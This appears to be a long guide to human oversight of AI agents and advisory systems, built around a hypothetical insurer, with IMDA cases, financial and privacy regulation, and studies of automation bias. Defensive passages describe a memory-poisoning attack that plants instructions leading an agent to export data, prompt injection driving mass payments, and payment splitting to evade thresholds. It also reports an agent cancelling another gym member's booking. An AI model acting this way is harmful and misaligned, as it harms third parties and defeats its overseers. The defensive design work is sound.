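Reviewers sometimes need options other than approving or refusing. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent carries it out, and asking for a written justification for high-risk actions. At the insurer, the handler could change the amount from €640 to €460 because the policy has an excess of €180. Refusing should take no longer than approving. If handlers have to fill in a form to refuse but can approve with a click, they will approve more often than they intend.

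The approval should cover only what the handler saw. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who bind an approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent can't alter the payment afterwards. If the sum changes from €640 to €6,400, the payment software should reject the payment and require a new approval. PYMNTS also reports an emerging rule that nobody should be able to carry out all three steps of requesting, approving and executing the same payment. The claims agent must therefore have no access to the approval screen, because a computer-use agent working in the handler's browser could otherwise click the button itself.

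### When nobody answers

IMDA advises organisations to deny an agent's action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers the action. If unanswered requests were approved automatically, an attacker would only need to wait for the weekend, when no one is there to respond, and a crash in the approval software would approve every request in the queue.

If a payment is denied, the agent must keep the claim open rather than refuse it, and tell the customer when a person will review it. After two hours, the request should go to a deputy with authority to approve the same sum, rather than to whoever is online.

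Refusing by default can also cause harm. A family with water coming through the ceiling, for example, can't wait until Monday. The insurer should authorise a small emergency action in advance, such as sending a plumber from an approved list for up to €300, and leave the larger payment for a handler. If the default causes hardship every weekend, the insurer should add staff or change the emergency limit, so that the decision stays with a person.

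The team should also test what the agent does after a refusal. A tester could reject a €900 payment and see whether the agent then tries two €450 payments. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw recommends testing both that the agent stops for approval and behaves properly when the approval doesn't come. In its example, somebody tells the agent to "clean up the folder", and the agent should show which files it would delete and wait for approval.

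### Why a hard limit is safer than an instruction

The insurer could write "never pay more than €500 without approval" in the agent's instructions, or it could set the payment software to reject larger payments from the agent's account. The model processes the instruction along with customers' emails and dozens of invoices, whereas the payment software applies the limit regardless of what those emails and invoices contain. IMDA warns in its OpenClaw guidance that such instructions may be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, particularly for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

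A limit helps only if the agent can't change it. IMDA recommends keeping the off switch, the rules on outside connections and the logs in a separate layer of software that the agent can't reach or modify. It applies the same idea to passwords. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate service inserts the real password from a secure store, so the agent has no password to leak.

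Hard limits can also stop attacks that look harmless at each step. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory, and IMDA describes how an attacker could plant two instructions in it at different times: one to gather all relevant data in a single place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. A person who read either instruction alone might see nothing wrong. A rule that blocks transfers to unknown addresses would stop the export even if nobody recognised the attack.

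An incident at a Melbourne gym shows what can happen when software doesn't enforce a rule. According to SC Media, a man asked his OpenClaw agent to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't restore the other person's place. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's places. Telling the agent to behave fairly might have helped, but a check in the booking system would have stopped any agent or dishonest member from doing this.

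*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) extends the principle to whole groups of agents. In its design, one specification defines which agents, tools and human checkpoints an application contains and how agents may change that arrangement while the application runs. Software outside the agents enforces the specification, so its limits don't depend on the agents restraining themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that the mechanism can run but not how well it would work in a busy company.

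Hard limits can fail silently. A network rule may look correct while another setting prevents it from taking effect, so IMDA recommends deliberately attempting forbidden actions. Hard limits also cover only what can be written as a rule. Software can reject a payment above €500, but it can't easily tell whether a photograph shows a burst pipe or a slow leak. The insurer still needs a model, a handler or both for judgements like that, and the payment limit determines how much a wrong one can cost.

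### Dayos and its three tiers

Dayos, the automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, sorts every type of ticket into one of three tiers. IMDA's account gives the shares:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms the proposed solution |
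| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Out of 1,000 tickets, engineers therefore approve 300 fixes and handle 100 tickets themselves. The middle tier is well designed because the agent does the slow work of reading logs and querying systems, then gives the engineer a summary with a probable cause. The engineer still needs access to the logs, since the summary could be wrong.

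The first tier deserves more suspicion because some of its actions can't be fully undone, although Dayos describes them all as fully reversible. If the agent gives an employee access to the payroll folder, an engineer can withdraw the access later, but the employee will still know what she read. A reviewer audits a selection of first-tier actions biweekly. The person who requests a solution also confirms it, so her confirmation is no protection if she shouldn't have access at all. An insurer that copied this scheme should put access to sensitive data in the second tier and require proof of identity before any password reset.

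The line between an "access request" in the first tier and a "permission modification" in the third must also be clear, because the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the third tier's restrictions should still apply. The safest way to ensure this is to give the agent's account no permission to make security changes. IMDA's write-up includes no error rates for any tier. Dayos will consider limited automation in the third tier once it has tested better safeguards.

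### Terminal 3 and authority for one pay cycle

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure, uses an agent to run its own monthly payroll. The agent has no standing authority to pay anyone. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a new digital credential before each cycle. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, which she sets at total base salary plus a margin.

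The agent also never receives the salaries, identity numbers or bank details. They stay in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that other software can't read. The agent works with reference codes instead. The environment checks every action the agent proposes against the credential, blocks any action outside the credential's terms, and records the blocked attempt in a log designed to reveal tampering.

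This is the closest of IMDA's examples to the delegation described above because it has a named grantor, a bounded task and an expiry. If an attacker takes over the agent in the middle of the month, the agent has no active authority for the attacker to use. The monthly renewal also requires a person to look at the total before any money moves.

However, the ceiling limits the total paid but does little to constrain individual payments. Suppose base salaries come to €400,000 and the margin is 5%. The agent could approve false expense claims totalling up to €20,000, if each was within its category's limit, and the transfer would go through. A mistake in the director's figures would go through too, because the hardware enforces whatever she declared. A second person should compare the ceiling and the contribution rates with the previous month's before she issues the credential. Terminal 3 sells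 this kind of technology, so it has a reason to describe the system favourably.

### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of banks and technology firms. SAFR is close to a general version of the checks at Terminal 3. Fintech News Singapore reports that it concerns agents that act on their own more than systems that only make recommendations. Such agents might initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications, according to the same report.

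SAFR isn't law, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that it isn't regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect either, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. A Singapore bank can ignore SAFR without breaking any rule, but it can't claim the regulator's approval just because it has adopted SAFR.

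The framework places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its parts. For the insurer's €640 payment, the agent first submits a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The software checks the agent's identity against a registry and stops any agent that isn't registered. It then retrieves the relevant rules from a controls repository, which holds the institution's policies, legal requirements, product rules and instructions from users.

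A component called the disposition engine applies those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. It would escalate a payment of €640 because the insurer's rule requires a handler above €500. It would auto-execute a payment of €200 to a verified account and deny a change of bank details. "Observe" presumably means that the action goes ahead while a person or system monitors it. An audit log records every decision, including those that allow an action, and any edit or deletion of earlier entries leaves a trace.

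Recording the authorisation with the action lets an investigator see later which rule allowed a payment and who wrote that rule. But the engine can apply only the rules that the institution has put in the repository. Without a rule on the total paid in a day, a thousand payments could each pass. The agent also supplies the reasons in the envelope, and a manipulated agent can give plausible ones. Rajah & Tann Asia lists uses in payments and treasury, wealth management and client engagement, which shows that firms find the framework workable. Error rates with and without the checkpoint would be better evidence that it makes agents safer.

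### Where to set the payment threshold

The €500 threshold has so far been a round number, but the insurer can calculate one. Suppose that 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, that a handler detects 80% of the wrong ones she reviews, and that each review costs €4, or six minutes of her time at €40 an hour. Suppose also that the insurer loses a wrong payment in full. Reviewing a payment of *L* euros prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × *L*, so it is worth the cost if

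0.01 × 0.8 × *L* > 4, which means *L* > €500

Suppose 800 of the agent's 1,000 daily claims are below €500 and average €200, while the other 200 are above €500 and average €2,000. Reviewing the larger claims costs €800 a day and prevents €3,200 in losses. Reviewing the smaller ones would cost €3,200 a day and prevent only €1,280. The insurer loses less by paying the smaller claims without review and accepting an expected loss of €1,600 a day, which it can reduce by sampling payments afterwards and correcting the causes of errors.

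The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the insurer can recover half of the money it pays by mistake, the threshold rises to €1,000. If the error rate is 2%, it falls to €250. If tired handlers detect only 40% of errors, it rises to €1,000, but the insurer should respond by improving the reviews rather than doing fewer of them. A handler who works from the same outdated summary as the agent will detect none of the wrong payments for slow leaks, so her review of them is not worthwhile at any threshold. The insurer should therefore measure the detection rate before it relies on the formula, for instance by adding known errors to the queue.

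The calculation covers only the insurer's losses. A wrongly refused claim harms the customer but saves the insurer money, so under this formula nobody would ever review a refusal. Larger claims may also have a higher error rate because they are more complicated, so the insurer should use the error rate for claims near the threshold instead of the average.

### Why the insurer also needs a daily cap

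The formula assumes that errors are rare and unrelated. If a changed document or a successful prompt injection makes the agent pay every claim it sees, the error rate is 100%, yet no single payment reaches the threshold. At one payment a second, the agent could make a thousand payments of €499 in about 17 minutes without a handler's approval. The total of €499,000 is more than 300 times the expected daily loss of €1,600.

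A daily cap on the total limits this. The agent's unreviewed payments normally come to €160,000 a day, so the insurer might cap them at €200,000 and have the payment software stop further unreviewed payments once the agent reaches that amount. The agent could still spend the full €200,000 in under seven minutes, so an hourly cap of €40,000 is also useful because it gives staff time to notice a problem before the agent reaches the daily cap.

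The software should add up payments to the same claim or the same account, since an agent could otherwise split a €900 payment in two. It should also count payments by any other agents that the claims agent starts. If each of ten such agents had its own cap of €200,000, the real limit would be €2 million. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in current authorisation systems, so the insurer shouldn't assume that the product it buys has them. The insurer may have to build this counting into its own payment software.

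Legitimate payments will sometimes reach the cap. If claims triple after a storm, the agent will stop before lunch, and customers with damaged roofs will have to wait. The director of claims should be able to raise the cap for that day, but the agent and the handlers should not. She should first read about 20 of the morning's payments, because the counter alone doesn't show whether a storm or a fault caused the increase.

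## Overseeing decision-support systems

The insurer's payment software can hold the claims agent to a €500 limit because every payment has to pass through it. The underwriting adviser only recommends prices, so it takes no action that the software could block. An underwriter enters the price in the quotation system, and in 398 of 400 files a day she enters the recommended one. She formally decides all 400, but if she looks only at the recommendation, the adviser is in effect setting the price.

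The difference also matters in law, because people often have extra rights when a decision about them is automated. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as human-made.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

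The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by having an employee confirm whatever the system produces. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

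The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes a passage saying that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that if the score did not count as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would only be preparing a decision and the lender could cite its own employee's involvement. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Michalsons, the court then sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where judges had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

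The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", but an insurer whose underwriters follow a vendor's recommendation in 99.5% of cases should assume that the judgment could apply. So should the vendor, because the automated decision may be the vendor's. If the insurer built the adviser itself, the reasoning about three parties fits less well, and the dispute would be about whether the underwriter really took part in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that token oversight isn't enough. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

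For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also be important enough. Charging a slightly higher premium for home insurance probably isn't, but refusing cover might be, particularly if the applicant's bank won't give her a mortgage without it. The insurer should therefore worry about Article 22 most when the adviser recommends declining the applicant.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the file was moving to the European Parliament. Companies should plan for the current wording until the EU adopts another.

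### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has been more specific about what the person must do. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) sets out what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

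An experienced underwriter with full authority still does not meet this definition if she never opens the file. This is the definition's main advantage over a rule that only requires a qualified person to sign.

When a business without such a reviewer makes a significant decision, it must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, generally let them opt out, and explain the system's logic and the outcome on request. Avoiding these extra duties is a good reason to train reviewers properly, but it is also a reason to declare them good enough whether or not they are. Initially, nobody outside the company checks this claim.

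The first draft of the rules would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency narrowed the definition after public comments, to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler to apply. The final definition therefore excludes a ranking that strongly influences a careful recruiter, which the draft would probably have covered.

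The agency also removed insurance from its list of significant decisions, so these rules would not cover the adviser's prices even if the insurer sold policies in California. The list still includes hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The insurer could still adopt the three-part definition for its underwriters, since it is short and an auditor can test each part.

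### Dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". He had vetoed an earlier bill of that name in October 2025 because he thought its rules too broad, as Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the vetoed bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. The new law's central rules cover only discipline and dismissal and apply from 1 July 2027.

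*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also give the employee a separate, plain-language notice that the decision was based primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

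The law's weak point is what it accepts as corroboration. Suppose the insurer has an office in California, and software there flags a claims handler who closes 14 claims a day when her colleagues close 25. A reviewer opens the same records, counts 14 and confirms the result. This may be enough, because the law lets reviewers corroborate an output with the data that produced it, but the reviewer has only checked the arithmetic. The claims themselves might have shown that the handler was assigned all the flooded-basement claims, which could explain her lower count. The law also lets reviewers use personnel files, samples of the employee's work and interviews, and a sensible employer would require at least one of these.

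The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over the phrase. Once employees or an official have shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager who can't show what else she looked at will have trouble proving that she didn't primarily rely on the system.

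The penalty is only $500 per violation, which won't deter a large company. Earlier, stronger versions of the bill would have let workers demand a copy of twelve months of their own data and sue for damages themselves, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final law gives workers a description of the data instead of a copy, and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

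### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It classes a use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using AI in this way, an agency must test the system and assess its impact. It must also monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use by giving written reasons.

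Terms like "principal basis", "primarily relies" and "draws strongly" are hard to apply because an official can always say that she considered other things. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by listing uses, whereas the American memorandum's test depends partly on how much weight the output carries. The EU's approach is easier to apply before launch, when nobody knows how people will treat the advice.

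The memorandum binds federal agencies and so matters to their suppliers, but it doesn't regulate private insurers or employers. The White House can replace a memorandum without going through Congress, so a supplier should check for a newer version before signing a contract.

### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The adviser would be high-risk under the AI Act if the insurer used it to price life insurance. The Act's duties would then be split between the provider and the deployer. An insurer that built the adviser itself would have both sets of duties.

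Article 14 concerns the provider's design. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For the adviser, this might mean a screen that shows which answers raised the applicant's price, and a way to enter a different price that takes no longer than accepting the recommended one. The underwriter must be able to do all of these things, but a provider can make them possible without the underwriter ever doing any of them.

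Article 14 requires people to check each result only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement where it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the uses people worry about most.

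"Separately" is the important word. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. If the second sees the first's answer and follows it, the figure stays close to 20% and the second check adds almost nothing. Even with separate screens, they may make the same mistake because both are looking at the same blurred photograph. An organisation that wants two reviewers for its own important decisions should hide each one's answer from the other until both have finished.

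Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority is the easiest of these to get wrong. If an underwriter needs her manager's signature to change a price by more than 5%, the manager has the authority over larger changes, and someone should check whether the manager reads the file. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer must tell people when a high-risk system from the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them.

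Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system, under Article 27. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long the company will use the system
- who is likely to be affected, and how it could harm them
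- how human oversight will work
- what the company will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the result. A private company that uses AI only to rank job applicants generally doesn't have this duty, even though the ranking system is high-risk.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. "An underwriter reviewed your application with the help of software" would be a poor explanation because it describes almost any case. A better one would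 say that the adviser recommended a 30% surcharge because of the applicant's blood pressure, and that the underwriter read the doctor's report and kept the surcharge for the same reason. The insurer can give that explanation only if the underwriter recorded her reasons at the time.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main duties. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Articles 14, 26 and 27 are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a company should ask a lawyer before assuming that the postponement covers requests for an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

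### Memos on wealth at Bank of Singapore

Private banks have to find out where a rich client's money came from, because it may be the proceeds of crime. At Bank of Singapore, the OCBC subsidiary, relationship managers and compliance staff used to compile this history by hand from the client's papers. IMDA describes a system that now helps them by reading tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then drafting a memo according to the bank's guidelines and benchmarks.

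The bank limits its agents to extracting, drafting and checking, and they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They don't decide whether to accept a client, how risky the client is or whether to lend. Reviewers check the work after the system has assessed the income and financial documents, and also approve the final memo.

The early check is the best part of the design. Suppose the system reads that a client sold a house for S$8 million but misses that he owned only half of it. A reviewer with the sale contract in front of her can find the mistake in a minute. If she receives only the finished memo, the numbers add up and she has no particular reason to open the contract.

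Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can't tell from a memo that the system missed a document. The bank could ask reviewers to list the two or three largest sources of wealth from the papers before they open the draft. IMDA's account is the company's own description of its system and gives no figures for errors, corrections or time saved.

### Recruitment checkpoints at X0PA

X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents score and rank candidates. According to IMDA, people must approve the results at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and can override a recommendation. Their feedback may then be used to improve the system.

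X0PA also trains recruiters to recognise particular failures, which is much more useful than telling them to be careful. An agent may misread an unusual career or give a low-confidence assessment of a candidate with a short record. An agent that conducts interviews may miss how a candidate communicates or a detail specific to the profession. A recruiter who knows this can look more closely at an applicant such as a nurse who spent six years running a restaurant.

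But she can only do that if she sees the nurse. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 at the top of the ranking. The software has in practice rejected the other 280. A checkpoint at shortlisting doesn't help them unless it also covers the bottom of the list. An employer could add 15 randomly chosen applications from the 280 to the recruiter's pile without marking which they are. If she regularly wants to interview one or two of the 15, the ranking is excluding good candidates.

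The recruiter should also treat the reasons beside each score with some caution. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its result. "Strong match because of project experience" may sound plausible even if the score depended on something else. The recruiter should check the stated reason against the CV, but even if the CV supports it, that doesn't prove the reason produced the score.

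This case is also the company's own account. IMDA gives no override rate, no comparison with hiring before the system was introduced, and no information about the people the system ranked low.

### Experts who received wrong advice

Both companies depend on an expert noticing when the software is wrong. Doctors have taken part in several experiments on exactly this.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but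 their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. There were only five radiologists in that group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Showing experts why a system reached its conclusion may not protect them from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with 457 US clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Among clinicians who also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

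Suppose the same two effects held elsewhere, and a share *q* of cases got the biased advice. The advice would do more harm than good once

11.3 × *q* > 2.9 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > about 20%

A decision-support system can improve the average decision and still seriously harm a minority. If an insurer's system advises underwriters well on modern houses but badly on old ones, the insurer's overall results may look better while owners of old houses pay the wrong price. The insurer should measure underwriters' accuracy separately for the kinds of file where the system is weakest.

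Training is the other common remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the recommendations were altered, the gap on those cases was about 28 points if the unaltered ones worked equally well in both groups.

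The researchers released this small trial before peer review. It had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't make the doctors immune. None of the three experiments involved real patients, with whom doctors might take more care, or less at the end of a long shift.

Underwriters may be worse placed than any of these doctors to recognize wrong advice. A doctor often learns within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but an underwriter who misprices a house may not find out for years, or ever, if the house never floods. The percentages can't be applied directly to underwriters, but the insurer has no good reason to assume that its underwriters resist wrong advice better than experienced radiologists do.

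### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and compared their requirements with research on how people behave. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and don't reliably tell the two apart. He also argued that the policies do harm, since a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer every objection by pointing to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee is blamed instead of the people who chose the system.

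Green wants to keep people in these decisions but reverse the burden of proof. He argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency goes ahead.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks better institutions can help. Democracies don't trust officials to be good either, so they use safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and courts. Oversight of AI could use similar arrangements. For example, an insurer might rotate its reviewers, have two of them decide the most serious cases, and let customers appeal to someone else.

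*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, suitable access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. On this view, many of the failures Green collected came from jobs that lacked one or more of these. That seems right for a clerk with 40 seconds per file, but it is less convincing for the experienced radiologists, who had the images, the skill and the power to disagree.

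The replies from Laux and from Sterz and colleagues don't meet Green's demand for evidence, because neither shows that a particular bank's or insurer's reviewers catch errors. A company can't learn this from a list of conditions or principles and has to check its own reviewers. Green's objection is strongest when a company keeps a reviewer mainly so it can say a person was involved. The best reason to keep a reviewer is that she does something other than catch errors, such as listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form.

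### A test for the insurer's underwriters

The head of underwriting could find out in about a month how much her staff decide for themselves. She needs to know whether they see the evidence before the system's recommendation, whether they can reject the recommendation without being penalized, and whether rejecting it changes the price. The one-month figure is illustrative.

For 20 files a day, the quotation system could hide the adviser's recommendation until the underwriter has read the application and entered her own price. At 15 minutes each, this takes the team five hours a day. Over 20 working days it produces 400 prices that the adviser didn't influence. Suppose 320 of them, or 80%, are within 5% of what the adviser would have recommended. In ordinary files, where the underwriter sees the recommendation from the start, the figure is 99.5%. The difference is

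99.5% − 80% = 19.5%

or 78 of the 400 files a day. In about that many, the recommendation seems to change the price the underwriter would otherwise have set.

This may be an improvement, because the adviser could be right and the underwriters wrong. To find out, a senior underwriter should price the 80 files on which they disagreed, without knowing which price was the adviser's and which was the underwriter's. If she sides with the adviser in 70, the underwriters are mostly right to follow it. If she sides with the underwriters in 40, they are giving up a sound judgement on about 39 ordinary files a day because they saw the adviser's price. In that case, the insurer should show the recommendation later in every file, at least for the kinds of house where the disagreements cluster.

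Penalties for refusing a system's recommendation are usually small and unofficial. If accepting takes a click and refusing takes a ten-minute form, an underwriter who refuses four of her 20 recommendations in a day loses 40 minutes and misses her target. She also risks blame. If she lowers the recommended price and the house then floods, her manager will want to know why she ignored the system, but nobody will ask why she accepted a price that turns out to be too low. The head of underwriting can look up the last ten refusals that ended badly and see what happened to the people who made them. To keep acceptance from being the safer choice, she should also have somebody question a few acceptances each week as closely as the refusals.

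Two refusals a day make 40 in the month, few enough to trace individually. The important number is how many of them changed the price a customer received. If a pricing manager later restored the adviser's figure in 30 cases, the underwriters changed only ten prices out of 8,000. The manager may have had good reasons, but in that case she holds the authority that the procedure gives to the underwriters, and she should be the one who reads the files.

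A refusal should also lead to corrections beyond the case at hand. Suppose an underwriter notices that the adviser is charging for slow leaks, which the policy doesn't cover, so she corrects the price and writes a note explaining why. If nobody else sees the note, the adviser will repeat the mistake, and a colleague may not notice it. The note should go to the owner of the policy wording, who can correct the outdated summary, and to whoever can reopen the earlier premiums.

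IMDA treats a low override rate and very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping, and the insurer already logs both. These figures can justify testing underwriters with known errors planted among the files, but they can't replace the test, which would show more directly what underwriters miss. If the test goes badly, the head of underwriting should stop describing the system as advisory. Until she has fixed the problem, she should keep the hard limit on premium changes and require anyone declining an applicant to read the full file first.

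## Writing down who may approve what

At the insurer, underwriters officially set the price, but a pricing manager who can restore the adviser's figure afterwards makes the final decision. An approval register is a written record of who may approve, suspend or change what in each deployment. It should settle who has final authority before anyone argues about a case. A spreadsheet is enough to start with, as long as the payment software and the code-hosting service apply the same limits.

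### Seven powers

"Sign-off" is too vague a word for a register, because it can refer to any of seven powers:

- to launch a deployment, or move it to the next stage of a rollout
- to widen its permissions, with a new tool, topic, data source or higher limit
- to approve an action before it takes effect
- to override what the system proposed, or correct it afterwards
- to suspend all or part of the deployment
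- to restart it
- to grant an exception to a rule, for one case or a short time

Someone who should have one of these powers often shouldn't have another. For example, a claims handler on the night shift should be able to stop the claims agent but not raise its spending limit.

It is easy to forget to record who may approve a restart. If the register leaves this out, whoever has the password will restart the system, probably an engineer who wants to end the outage. Widening an agent's authority is also easy to mistake for maintenance. Raising its limit from €500 to €1,000 takes a few keystrokes, but the agent then pays claims that a handler used to check.

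### What to record for each power

Each entry starts with a role, because people change jobs, followed by the current holder's name and telephone number. It also needs a deputy. Someone who works eight hours a day for 220 days a year is at work for 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 20%. The claims agent runs all the time, so if only one person holds a power, nobody is available to use it about 80% of the time.

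The limit should be something software can check, such as a sum or a list of files, rather than a vague phrase like "small claims". The evidence field lists what the person must have seen before she uses the power. The expiry field gives the date or event after which her approval no longer counts. The last field lists people who may not use the power in a particular case because of a conflict of interest, even if their role would normally allow it.

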